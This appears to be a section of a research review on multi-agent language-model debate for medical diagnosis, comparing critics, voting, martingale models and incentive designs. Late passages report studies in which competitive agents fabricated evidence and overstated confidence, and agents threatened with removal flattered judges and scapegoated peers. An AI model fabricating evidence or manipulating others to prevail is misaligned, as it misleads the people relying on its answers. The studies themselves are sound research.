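Correcting a diagnosis by conversation predates the Catfish Agent. Ke, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations*, used 16 real cases that doctors had misdiagnosed because of a cognitive bias. In one, doctors attributed an elderly woman's cough and breathlessness to heart failure. She had tuberculosis, and was taking infliximab, an arthritis drug that suppresses part of the immune system.

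Agents running on GPT-4 received only what the doctors had known before their first diagnosis. One agent proposed a diagnosis and a devil's advocate attacked it. In the best of three set-ups, a senior doctor also pointed out possible biases, and a recorder summed up. The study ran each set-up five times on every case. The first diagnosis was wrong in all 80 runs, but after the discussion the correct diagnosis was among the top two in 61 of them (76%). Three human doctors, who worked without such a discussion and could list three diagnoses, included the correct one 48% of the time.

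Conversation can evidently correct misleading first diagnoses. But Ke and colleagues told the first agent to make quick assumptions, so the starting score of zero probably understates what GPT-4 could do alone. Because the first answer was never right, the results also do not show whether the devil's advocate would turn right answers into wrong ones. The devil's advocate took part in all three set-ups, so its own contribution remains unknown. The set-up that replaced the senior doctor with a subject expert scored 69%, and the one with neither scored 64%.

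In *A Layered Debating Multi-Agent System for Similar Disease Diagnosis*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) create disagreement by giving each agent background knowledge about a different disease, rather than by assigning a critic. Each agent chooses a diagnosis, and those who chose the same one combine their reasons in a report. The groups then read each other's reports, look up facts in a medical database and reconsider. This repeats until they all agree. If the diagnoses stay tied for more than three rounds, a new agent casts the deciding vote.

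The agents know which diagnoses are still under consideration but not how many agents support each, a rule Zhao and colleagues included to reduce the pressure to conform. In an ordinary debate without the groups, agents could see which diagnosis was popular and often converged on it even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by 3.6%. The full system raised GPT-4's accuracy from 53.2% to 60.3% on 248 English questions whose options the researchers had rewritten to include easily confused diseases. Some of that gain came from the database and a tidied version of the patient's details.

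An assigned critic has one advantage over this design, which is that it can introduce a diagnosis that no agent has mentioned. The layered debate never considers the right disease if none of the agents initially chooses it. Depending on the model, up to 20% of the initial lists omitted the right disease, and in those cases the debate could not reach the correct diagnosis.

### Does a critic also unsettle right answers?

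The obvious objection to an assigned critic is that it has to find fault with right answers too, and reconsidering a right answer can do harm. Tang and colleagues describe a patient with diabetes and previous abdominal surgery who had a blocked bowel. DeepSeek-R1 correctly attributed the blockage to scar tissue from the surgery, then considered nerve damage from the diabetes and changed its answer, although the evidence for nerve damage was weaker. No critic was involved, but a critic's job is to raise this sort of alternative.

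How much this matters depends on how often the group is right to begin with. Let *p* be the share of first answers that are right, *c* the share of wrong answers that criticism corrects, and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils. Criticism raises accuracy only if

$$(1-p)\,c > p\,h, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p < \frac{c}{c+h}$$

Suppose criticism corrects 40% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones. It would then help any group whose initial accuracy is below 80%. The gain would be large on the hard MedQA questions, where GPT-4o starts at about 36%. But for a model that gets 94.7% of ordinary MedQA questions right, criticism would correct about two answers in every hundred and spoil about nine.

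These rates are roughly what Zhao and colleagues report for their best models. They write that debate corrected nearly 40% of GPT-4's initial errors and that the losses stayed below 10%, but the second figure may be a share of all questions rather than of its right answers. GPT-4's accuracy on their harder Chinese set rose from 60.0% to 66.3%. If its initial answers in the debate were about as accurate as its answers alone, correcting 40% of the errors would have added 16 points, so it must have lost almost 10 points by abandoning about one in six of its right answers.

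The spoiling rate isn't fixed, though, and may be much lower on easy questions. Qwen2 answered 97.8% of the standard Chinese questions correctly alone and 98.5% with the layered debate, so the debate can't have spoiled many right answers. This may be because agents in that system argue only when they disagree. Protocols that require objections, such as MAD, have done worse. Wang and colleagues' critic falls between the two, since it is told to look for faults but may decline to intervene. They don't report how many right answers it spoiled, and in the one failure they describe, the moderator instead kept a wrong answer despite the critic's objection.

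Psychologists have compared real and assigned dissent in people. In one experiment, recounted in Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018), participants who favored low compensation in a case learned that two others agreed with them. In some groups, another member argued for a high sum. Participants were told either that this was the member's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical. When participants then wrote down their thoughts, those who had heard a devil's advocate had mostly thought of more support for their original view. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, followed this up by measuring the number and quality of the solutions that groups produced. Groups with sincere dissenters again did better than those with devil's advocates.

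Assigned dissent has some use in human groups. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Some groups used a devil's advocate, and the others used dialectical inquiry, in which people develop an opposing plan from opposite assumptions. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than those using dialectical inquiry but took longer. Every group used one of the two methods, so the experiment can't show whether either is better than ordinary discussion.

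In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth's explanation is that you can't really argue with someone who is only playing a role. It is unclear whether this applies to language models. In one of Wang and colleagues' published transcripts, the moderator refers to the critic by its title, so it can identify the source of the objection, but it still changes its answer. Unlike people, who may discount an assigned critic too much, language models may not discount one enough.

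*Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) goes further in the direction Nemeth warns against. Its prompt tells each critic to point out errors in another agent's answer, without asking whether the critic agrees with that answer. The rationale is that agents told simply to reason well tend to defer to one another, and that deliberately one-sided critics should test every argument harder.

Nemeth also says that a dissenter can free a group from a majority's influence even when the dissenter is wrong, which is probably the best reply to the objection. In the ALS case, a critic who wrongly argued for HLA-DR2 would still have to bring up the upturned toe, which counts against an SMN1 mutation. The group might then move to SOD1 or adopt the critic's mistake, depending on how the other agents treat a plausible argument for a wrong answer. Nemeth's experiment would be easy to repeat with language models.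 Researchers could give a group the same objection in every run, describe it as sincere in half the runs and as assigned in the other half, and count both the right answers lost and the wrong ones corrected.

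## The view that agents should pool independent answers

Switching modes and assigning a critic are meant to make agents argue better, but other researchers doubt that agents need to argue at all. In their view, every agent has the same goal, the right diagnosis, and the difficulty is statistical. Several answers are more useful than one only if the agents make different mistakes, because then the right answer can get more votes than any single wrong one. Discussion makes this less likely because agents that read each other's answers start to make the same mistakes.

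### What a vote amplifies

Suppose each agent picks SOD1, the right answer to the ALS question, 40% of the time, and no agent sees another's answer. The result of a plurality vote then depends on how the other 60% is split among the four distractors. Each might get 15%, or SMN1 might get 45% and the other three 5% each. The table gives the chance that an answer wins if a random draw settles ties.

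| Voters | Even spread: SOD1 wins | Strong distractor: SOD1 wins | Strong distractor: SMN1 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46% | 41% | 49% |
| 11 | 71% | 43% | 57% |
| 101 | 99.9% | 29% | 71% |

With three voters and wrong votes spread evenly across the distractors, SOD1 gets at least two votes 35.2% of the time. In another 32.4% of cases, it ties with two distractors at one vote each. It wins a third of those ties, which adds 10.8 percentage points and brings its total to 46%.

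The agents are equally accurate in both cases. A vote takes whichever answer the agents favour, however slightly, and makes it nearly certain to win as the group grows. With a strong distractor, that answer is the wrong one, and 1,001 voters would choose SOD1 only about 4% of the time. (The small rise from 41% to 43% occurs because the three weak distractors sometimes win in a group of three and hardly ever in a group of eleven.)

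The classical result is the jury theorem, published by the French mathematician Condorcet in 1785. It concerns two options and voters who are each right with the same probability, independently. If that probability is above one half, a majority of a large enough group is almost certainly right, and if it is below one half, almost certainly wrong. With two options, 101 voters who are each right 40% of the time would reach the right answer about 2% of the time. With five options, the right answer only needs more votes than each of the others, so 40% accuracy can be enough.

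Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove a version for *K* options. If the right answer leads its closest rival by a margin Δ and the number of voters, *N*, is above $K/\Delta^2$, then

$$P(\text{vote is wrong}) \le e^{-\left(\Delta\sqrt{N/K}\,-\,1\right)^2}$$

The formula gives a very loose lower bound. In the even-spread example, where Δ is 0.25, it guarantees 101 voters only a 1.5% chance of a right answer, while the true figure is 99.9%. More importantly, it assumes that the agents already favour the right answer, but a plausible wrong answer can attract more of them.

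"Independent" needs some care here. In the strong-distractor case no agent has influenced any other, and in that sense the votes are independent. But if the agents are copies of one model reading one vignette, they all have the same weakness for SMN1, and over many questions they will tend to be wrong together. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, express the cost of such correlated errors as a smaller effective number of voters:

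$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

where ρ measures how strongly any two agents' answers go together, from 0 to 1. At ρ = 0.3, eleven agents are worth 2.75 independent ones and 101 agents only 3.3. This seems to be a practical problem as well as a theoretical one. Kohli (2026), as *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports, found that panels of language model judges carry far fewer effective votes than they have members. Adding more copies of the same model therefore soon stops helping.

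### Why talk leaves the average belief where it was

Discussion might do no better than voting, even if voting has limits. Choi and colleagues argue this with a theorem that debate is a martingale, a random quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

In this model, an agent keeps a positive number $\alpha^{(k)}$ for each option *k*, which works like a tally of evidence. The tallies define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of answer probabilities. To answer, the agent draws one set of probabilities from this distribution and then draws an answer from that set. Overall, it gives option *k* with probability $\alpha^{(k)}/S$, where *S* is the sum of its tallies. Its belief in the right answer, *p*, is the probability that it gives that answer. The larger an agent's tallies, the harder it is to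 change its beliefs.

In each round the agent reads *n* answers, including its own last one, and adds 1 to an option's tally for every answer that chose it. If *c* of the answers are right, its new belief is

$$p' = \frac{Sp + c}{S + n}$$

Each answer is right with a probability equal to the belief of the agent that gave it. The expected value of *c* is therefore $n\bar{p}$, where $\bar{p}$ is the average belief of the agents it reads, and

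$$\mathbb{E}[p'] = \frac{Sp + n\bar{p}}{S + n}$$

If $\bar{p}$ equals *p*, the right-hand side is simply *p*, so the agent can't expect the round to bring it closer to the truth.

For example, three identical agents in the strong-distractor case each have a tally of 4 for SOD1, 4.5 for SMN1 and 0.5 for each of the others. *S* is 10, and after a round in which everyone reads all three answers, each agent's belief in SOD1 is (4 + *c*)/13.

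| Agents that answered SOD1 | Chance | New belief in SOD1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 30.8% |
| 1 | 43.2% | 38.5% |
| 2 | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 53.8% |

The average of the last column, weighted by the chances, is exactly 40%, because the discussions that go well offset the ones that go badly.

Identical agents that all read one another's answers always meet the condition, because they start with the same belief and see the same ones. In a mixed group, an agent's belief can drift. If an agent with a belief of 70% talks to two with beliefs of 40%, and all have tallies of 10, its belief is expected to fall to 65.4% while theirs rise to 42.3%. The group's average stays at 50%. The condition can also fail when agents are arranged in a line or ring and read only their neighbours' answers.

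The theorem is about the average agent, but the group's answer comes from a vote, which discussion does affect. In the worked round, all three agents finish with the same new belief, so an unlucky round misleads them all. If discussion makes 101 agents unanimous without changing their average belief, the group is right 40% of the time, no better than one agent. Without discussion, the vote would have been right 99.9% of the time if wrong answers were evenly spread, but only 29% of the time if SMN1 was in the lead. Discussion therefore hurts in the first case and helps in the second, but it helps only by making the group worse at amplifying what its members believe.

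One fair objection to this model is that its agents count answers and ignore reasons. It can't represent an agent that first answers SMN1, then reads about the upturned toe and realises that SMN1 can't explain it. The theorem therefore proves that discussion is neutral only for agents that just count answers. Experiments are needed to tell whether real agents do much more than that. The model also needs a fixed list of options. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) argues that the result need not hold for open-ended tasks, although Choi and colleagues think one could group free-text answers by meaning and count the answers in each group.

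### What Choi and colleagues measured

Their experiments used five copies of a small model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B, on seven sets of questions. They compared a vote on the opening answers with three forms of debate, each run for two, three and five rounds. The table shows average accuracy, with the best of the nine debates in the last column.

| Model | One agent | Vote | Best debate |
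|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

The results on 272 questions from a professional medicine exam are less one-sided. The vote scored 82.0% with Llama agents, while the debates scored between 58% and 80%. With Qwen agents, the vote scored 79.4% and every debate scored slightly higher, from 80.5% to 81.6%. When the Qwen agents played a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer, the best debate scored 84.2% and the vote 82.4%, a difference of five questions.

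Choi and colleagues also tracked the average accuracy of the individual agents, which should stay flat if debate is a martingale. On medicine, Qwen's average stayed between 80.1% and 80.3% for five rounds. On formal logic, it fell in every round, from 49.4% to 40.5%. On arithmetic, Qwen working alone was right 81.4% of the time, but the agents' average was already down to 54.0% in the first round of debate that the paper lists. It was flat in later rounds, but apparently only because most of the drop had already happened. The theorem therefore describes Qwen's medical debates well, but on formal logic and arithmetic the agents did worse than it predicts.

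Some earlier studies found a clear advantage for debate, but faulty marking may explain part of it. Choi and colleagues scored the vote at 67.0% and debate at 75.3% on a set of school maths problems when they used an older program to extract the final answer from each agent's text. When they told agents to write the answer in a fixed format, the vote scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *Breaking the Martingale Curse* that voting is enough only on easy questions. They selected questions that a single agent consistently got wrong. On those from MedQA, a vote of five agents was right 9.4% of the time, while the debates were right 20% to 21% of the time. They conclude that debate is indispensable for such questions. But random guessing among four or five options would score 20% to 25%. As with the hard PubMedQA questions, a group can gain here simply by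 dropping its most popular answer. In a further comparison on these questions with GPT-4o-mini, the vote and the most common form of debate both scored 23.2%.

### What could make discussion better than neutral

Discussion would help if right answers had more influence than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues tested the ideal case by using the answer key to lock an agent's answer as soon as it was right. Qwen's score in the two-round medical debate rose from 80.5% to 89.0%. This upper limit is generous because the lock also preserves lucky guesses. They also tested two rules that didn't use the key. One rule told agents to keep an answer that matched the majority, and another told them to adopt the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both rules improved on ordinary debate, but their average scores were still just below that of a plain vote.

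One way to give right answers more influence is to weight them by confidence. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, prove that the expected belief in the right answer rises if agents tend to be more confident when they are right. Suppose an agent with a belief of 40% and tallies of 10 reads one peer's answer, which is right 40% of the time. If right answers count double, its expected belief becomes

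$$0.4 \times \tfrac{6}{12} + 0.6 \times \tfrac{4}{11} \approx 41.8\%$$

If wrong answers count double, it falls to 38.2%. The effect can therefore be positive or negative, depending on whether agents are more confident when they are correct. A good distractor tends to make an agent confident in a wrong answer.

Zhu and colleagues didn't trust the models' own confidence either. They trained agents on questions with known answers, rewarding high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones. On professional medicine, debate with the trained agents scored 81.8% for both Qwen and Llama, compared with 80.6% and 80.9%, respectively, for a vote. These gains are small but in the direction the theorem predicts.

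Zhu and colleagues also tried starting the debate with more varied answers, by sampling ten and keeping the most varied set of five. For Qwen, this raised the chance that at least one of the five was right from 79% to 91%. It doesn't change how beliefs move afterwards, and the researchers have to assume that a group with more distinct answers is never less likely to end up right. That is doubtful, because choosing for variety also takes away the right answer's lead in the vote. On the medical questions, accuracy rose to 82.2% for Qwen but fell slightly to 80.5% for Llama. Combining the varied start with trained confidence did best, at 82.5% and 84.2%. Agents trained to combine answers without the confidence reward scored 80.5% and 79.7% from the same varied start, so confidence seems to contribute something.

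In the strong-distractor example, five agents that are each right 40% of the time will produce at least one vote for SOD1 in 92% of cases. Their answers are already varied enough, but the agents have no way to recognise the correct one.

Liu, Chen and colleagues add this ability to the model. After reading its peers, an agent adds *m* units to its own tallies on the strength of its own critique. If the critique gives the right answer δ more units than the agent's existing belief would have, then

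$$\mathbb{E}[p'] = p + \frac{\delta}{S + m + n}$$

In the three-agent example, suppose each agent adds two units to its tally. Based on its current belief, it would put 0.8 of them on SOD1. If noticing the toe makes it put 1.4 there instead, δ is 0.6 and its expected belief in SOD1 rises from 40% to 44%. The same δ in the next round adds only three percentage points because the tallies have grown. Meanwhile, the agents' answers become more alike, which makes the vote less useful. Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest that this is why debates often improve for a round or two and then get worse.

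Defenders of BEACOF and of the assigned critic in effect assume that δ is positive, on the grounds that checking an argument is easier than finding a diagnosis. If they are right, the martingale theorem does not count against their methods. Liu, Chen and colleagues train models to have a positive δ by showing them two of their own solutions to a problem and rewarding a correct final answer. This improved debates on competition maths, but they did not test it on medicine.

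Liu, Zhang and colleagues try to identify the agent with the right answer without asking it to judge any arguments. In their system, AceMAD, agents privately predict what the others believe, and those that predict well gain weight in the final answer. The idea is that an agent that knows SMN1 is wrong will still expect others to choose it, while agents that believe in SMN1 will expect everyone to agree. If four agents out of five are sure of SMN1 and predict unanimity, each scores 0.875 out of 1. The fifth, which knows SMN1 is wrong and expects the others to choose it, scores 1. But an agent that wrongly favours HLA-DR2 and expects the rest to say SMN1 would score just as well, because the score depends only on how well an agent predicts the others' beliefs.

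The results are also unstable. On the hard MedQA questions, AceMAD raised GPT-4o-mini from about 24% to 38% or 39%. With a large Qwen3 model, it scored 69.7% after two rounds and 27.1% after three, while a vote scored 56.5%. The paper's reported average gain of 20.31 points comes from an arithmetic error. The six scores behind it average 43.3%, not 49.9%, so the gain is about 13.6 points.

### A theorem that debate beats a vote

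In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion from Choi and colleagues. In their model, each agent's answer depends on a hidden "concept", a way of understanding the question. In the ALS case, the concepts might be "this is ALS" and "this is spinal muscular atrophy". Each agent treats its peers' replies as evidence about which concept is right and updates by Bayes' rule. Hu and colleagues assume that the replies are independent once the concept is fixed, and that at least one opening reply fits the true concept better than it fits any other concept. From these assumptions they derive that accuracy rises in every round and that the final answer is more accurate than a vote on the opening replies.

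The proof has two gaps. First, one good reply does not guarantee progress, because the agent also treats bad replies as evidence. Suppose an agent starts undecided between the two diseases. One peer's reply doubles the odds of ALS, and two other replies each halve them. The odds are now one to two, so the agent's belief in ALS has dropped from 50% to 33%. Second, Hu and colleagues compare a round containing a good reply with one containing none, which doesn't show that a round with a good reply improves on the previous round.

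The other gap is the proof's assumption that the opening vote is about as likely to be right as the average agent, apart from "minor discrepancies" that vanish in large groups. In the even-spread example, the agents' average accuracy is 40%, but a vote of 101 agents is right 99.9% of the time, and this 60-point difference is the whole advantage of voting.

Their experiments, in which seven agents judged answers or assessed statements, showed more modest results. Debate beat the vote in 15 of 22 comparisons, lost in six and tied in one. Llama lost almost eight points on one set. After two rounds on one of the sets, most groups had become unanimously right or unanimously wrong, which is the loss of independence that supporters of voting worry about. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) uses nearly the same formula but concludes more cautiously that discussion can strengthen the right answer when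 replies are diverse and entrench a shared misconception when they are correlated.

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, treat the two theorems as descriptions of different situations. Discussion is neutral among similar agents, and corrective when one of them has a right and informative answer. Their system therefore lets a leader answer alone and brings in a peer only when the probabilities of the leader's words suggest low confidence. If the system brings in a peer on 30% of questions, the peer is right on half of them, and a right peer raises the leader's accuracy by 20 points, the overall gain is at least three points. This estimate assumes that a wrong peer does no harm. It also leaves out cases where the leader is confidently wrong about SMN1, so the system doesn't bring in a peer.

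### When agents speak in turn

Agents answer at the same time in all of these models, but in MAC the three doctor agents speak in turn, which creates a further danger that economists call an information cascade.

Suppose the agents face a simpler choice, between SOD1 and SMN1, and each agent's own reading of the vignette is right 60% of the time. The first agent gives its own view. If the second agrees, the third has good reason to join them even if its own reading points the other way, since two readings outweigh one. The third agent's answer then gives the fourth no new information, so the fourth and every later agent are in the same position as the third. If the first two disagree, their answers cancel out and the third agent relies on its own reading, as the first did.

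A pair of agents starts a correct cascade with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and a wrong one with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The group therefore reaches the right cascade 0.36/0.52, or 69%, of the time, however many agents it has. If 101 agents had answered separately, their majority would have been right 98% of the time. Each agent in the cascade makes the best use of what it has seen, but the later agents' readings don't affect the group's answer.

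Real agents also give reasons, and a third doctor that mentions the toe could break the cascade. Choi and colleagues leave speaking in turn for future work, so their experiments don't show how often this happens. An easy precaution, though, is to have every agent commit to an answer before reading any other agent's, as ReConcile and MedAgents do.

### What the agents have to tell each other

The strongest reason for doctors to talk is that they know different things about the patient. Suppose the man with ALS saw two specialists. One examined only his arm, found the wasting and weak reflexes, and suspected spinal muscular atrophy. The other examined only his leg, found the stiffness and the upturned toe, and suspected multiple sclerosis. Neither would vote for ALS, so no way of counting their votes could produce it. If they shared their findings, the combination would point to ALS almost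 at once.

In MedQA every agent reads the same vignette, including the findings in both the forearm and the toe. An agent can point out something another has overlooked, but it can't supply a finding the other never had. Much of the value of a hospital case conference comes from sharing such findings, so poor results for discussion on MedQA are little evidence about settings where the agents hold different evidence. For the same reason, the usefulness of case conferences is a weak argument for having copies of one model discuss an exam question.

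Agents can still differ in what they know about medicine. They do so by design in Zhao and colleagues' layered debate, and models from different companies may have learned different facts in training. An agent that knows that SOD1 mutations cause ALS can share that fact with one that doesn't. Copies of one model with the same prompt have much less to share, since they generally know the same facts.

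## Do the agents' interests conflict, and does competition help?

Suppose the agents are rewarded only if the group answers the ALS question correctly. This is a common-interest setting, which *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) calls a common-payoff game. An agent that has been defending an SMN1 mutation then gains when a peer points out the upturned toe, because the group is now more likely to earn the reward. The answers SMN1 and SOD1 compete, since the group can return only one, but the agents that proposed them have the same interests.

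### The case for calling diagnosis a mixed setting

Fang and colleagues class MedQA as mixed because the agents work together on the diagnosis while they "compete to eliminate incorrect distractors". But eliminating a distractor doesn't hurt any of the agents. Members of a quiz team also argue about which answer to give, and none of them is worse off when the team drops a wrong one. The agents' interests do conflict in the same paper's mock trials, where they play opposing counsel and a verdict that suits one side hurts the other.

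"Competition" here may just mean a critical way of talking, as in BEACOF's competitive mode. Agents with a common interest may well need to talk that way. The Catfish Agent, for example, criticises its peers on the group's behalf. This is a reasonable use of the word, but it turns the claim that competition helps into a claim about how agents should talk, which only experiments can settle. It also makes the strategic side less worrying. In a common-payoff game, the plan that is best for the group is always an equilibrium, because no agent can raise its own reward by departing from it.

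A second argument is that agents can't see one another's abilities, so each has to decide how far to trust the others. This is a real difficulty, but it comes from missing information rather than conflicting interests. Hao and colleagues treat payoffs and information as separate elements of a game, and either can change without the other. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) includes the card game Hanabi among its examples of games of pure common interest. Players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only limited hints, so they spend the whole game guessing what the others know, but they win or lose together. Similarly, an agent that is unsure of a peer's ability should ask for reasons and check them, but it has no cause to suspect the peer of deliberately leaving out the toe.

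Rewards can make the agents' interests conflict. A prompt can tell an agent that it wins if its diagnosis prevails, a judge can rank agents against each other, and training might leave a model with a habit of defending its first answer. BEACOF does little of this. Its prompt template refers to the other agents as "opponents", and the coordinator's payoffs depend partly on how well a message fits the mode the agent chose. But two agents can both score 10, and neither scores higher for having its own diagnosis adopted.

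### When an agent gains by winning

Ma and colleagues write an agent's reward as a weighted sum of a task goal and a competitive goal. For a group diagnosis, the sum could be

$$R = \lambda_1 \cdot (\text{the group is right}) + \lambda_2 \cdot (\text{the agent's own answer is adopted})$$

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. If λ₂ is zero, the agent cares only about the diagnosis.

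Suppose an agent has proposed SMN1 and a peer has proposed SOD1. After some discussion, the agent gives its own answer a 30% chance of being right and its peer's 60%. If the group adopts SMN1, the agent's expected reward is 0.3λ₁ + λ₂, and if the group adopts SOD1, it is 0.6λ₁. The agent therefore expects a higher reward if the group adopts SMN1 whenever λ₂ exceeds 0.3λ₁, even though it thinks SOD1 is twice as likely to be right.

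The threshold is simply the gap between the two probabilities.

| Agent's belief in its own answer | Agent's belief in its peer's answer | It gains by prevailing if λ₂/λ₁ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 50% | 0.05 |
| 30% | 60% | 0.30 |
| 5% | 90% | 0.85 |

A small reward for winning therefore affects only close calls. With λ₂ at 0.2λ₁, the agent gives way in the second and third rows. It holds out in the first, where it estimates that doing so lowers the group's accuracy by five percentage points. By the agent's own estimate, holding out can never lower the group's accuracy by more than λ₂/λ₁.

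But that estimate may be badly wrong. An agent misled by the distractor into giving SMN1 a 70% chance will defend it even if λ₂ is zero, so stubbornness in a debate is poor evidence of a conflict of interest. The limit also assumes that the agent only holds out. An agent that wants to win might instead leave out the toe or overstate the family history, misleading peers who would otherwise have got the answer right.

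A common interest isn't enough to prevent mistakes either, because agents can share an interest in the wrong thing. If agents are rewarded for reaching agreement, they all gain by agreeing on SMN1, whether or not it is correct. This common-payoff game rewards premature consensus.

### Debating to win over a judge

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of payoff for two debaters. Competitive debaters take opposite sides, and each gains if a judge accepts its side. Consensus-seeking debaters gain if they agree. Collaborative debaters gain by giving the judge information about the right answer.

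They prove that competition alone does not guarantee that debate helps the judge. If both debaters argue equally hard whatever the truth is, the judge learns nothing from them and should ignore them. Once it does, neither debater can gain by changing what it says. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. They also prove that if debaters seeking consensus drop disagreements that would sometimes have changed the judge's decision, the judge does worse than it would with the full discussion.

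The first proof shows only that a bad equilibrium exists, and real debaters may not end up in it. In a debate about the ALS case, the agent assigned to SMN1 has good reason to leave out the toe, but its opponent has equally good reason to mention it. Chen and colleagues also rank competition last among the three kinds of debate, but the comparison is unfair because it uses the worst equilibrium for competitive debate and the best one for the other two.

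Their experiments are more persuasive. Pairs of models had to decide whether an answer written by GPT-4 contained a mistake, and the first model in each pair also acted as the judge. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives more weight to catching mistakes than to avoiding false alarms.

| Pair of models | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 82.2 | 56.4 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
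| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini | 82.2 | 80.2 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 24.9 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 57.0 | 81.6 | 84.7 |

Competitive debaters made up evidence and overstated their confidence, and the judge often believed them. Consensus-seeking debaters mostly repeated each other. The harm from competition depended heavily on the judge. The first two rows use the same two models in swapped roles, and their results differ by 24 points.

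Payoffs don't explain some of the gap between competition and collaboration. A competitive debater may have to defend an answer it would otherwise reject. The collaborative debaters also had a program check their quotations, and they skipped the debate if they agreed at the start. Adding the skip rule to the competitive debate improved its scores, but they were still lower than the collaborative debate's with every pair. For GPT-4o-mini and Llama, the two kinds of cooperation scored within a point or two of each other over ten repeated runs, so avoiding competition mattered far more than the exact cooperative instruction.

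Competitive debate has done better elsewhere, helping a judge in two 2024 studies that Chen and colleagues cite, one by Khan and colleagues and one by Kenton and colleagues. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, adds that the gains in Kenton and colleagues' study came on tasks where the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. Each debater then has a reason to reveal what the other leaves out, and the judge has no other way to find out. This doesn't apply to groups that answer MedQA, because every agent reads the same vignette. A busy doctor choosing between two agents that have read a patient's entire record might be in the judge's position, and I think that is the strongest argument for competition in medicine.

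### Agents under threat of removal

Ma and colleagues created a much stronger conflict of interest in their Hunger Game Debate of September 2025 by threatening to remove losing agents from the platform. They told the four agents, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, that the discussion was a zero-sum game with a single winner, and that an agent could win only if an evaluator adopted its proposal. In each round, the agents read the discussion so far and submitted new proposals at the same time. The same four models also held an ordinary debate without the threat.

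Strictly speaking, this is an extreme mixed-motive game. The prompt also told agents that completing the task came first, so λ₁ was not zero. Dafoe and colleagues point out that the interests of more than two players can't all be directly opposed, because two of them can usually gain by cooperating against a third.

The agents answered hard search questions with known answers, wrote research proposals and wrote persuasive essays. None of these tasks was medical. The proposals and essays have no answer key, so the researchers had a language model check their claims against web search results and give a factuality score from 0 to 1. A language model also scored the agents' messages for boasting, inflammatory language, belittling of opponents and flattery, which the table combines as over-competition.

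| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | With the threat | With the threat and a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search: accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Search: over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Research proposals: factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Research proposals: over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Essays: factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Essays: over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

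The fall in search accuracy is so small that distinguishing it from chance would take roughly 800 independent answers in each condition, and a larger group of ten threatened agents scored 0.23. The threat hurt the open-ended tasks far more, reducing factuality by about half or more. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents have more room to compete when there is no right answer to converge on. If so, a multiple-choice diagnosis should suffer less than, say, a written treatment plan, but nobody has tested this.

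The fair judge reduced over-competition on all three tasks and restored some of the lost factuality, but it halved accuracy on the search questions. When the judge instead favoured one agent regardless of quality, several models flattered it more. When the agents themselves voted on whose proposal was worst, their votes became more self-serving as the debate went on. On the research proposals, the score for scapegoating (criticising others to save oneself) rose from 0.04 in the first round to 0.48 in the third.

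A reward for winning can therefore create a real conflict, at least in how agents behave. But most of this behaviour appeared only under an explicit threat. The same models showed little of it in ordinary debate, which suggests that λ₂ is small unless somebody raises it.

### Paying agents to be right

Rewarding agents for correct answers might help, even if rewarding them for winning does harm. Wynn and colleagues took this idea from political science, where researchers have found that people's answers to factual questions show less partisan bias when they are paid for correct ones. They told each agent to maximise its total payoff from correct answers, and repeated this goal each time the agent read its peers' answers and updated its own. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and answered commonsense and general-knowledge questions and school maths problems.

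The promise did not significantly reduce changes from right answers to wrong ones, however many peers agreed with the agent. The payoff creates no conflict, since no agent loses when another is right, but it gives an agent good reason to copy any peer that seems more likely to be right. If an agent answers SOD1, then reads two confident arguments for SMN1 and believes them, it maximises its expected payoff by switching. The promise can help only if the agent still believes its first answer and switches for some other reason, such as a trained habit of agreeing. The result could mean that the agents were persuaded, or that one line in a prompt is too weak to override such a habit. The experiment can't tell us which, but neither explanation involves opposed interests.

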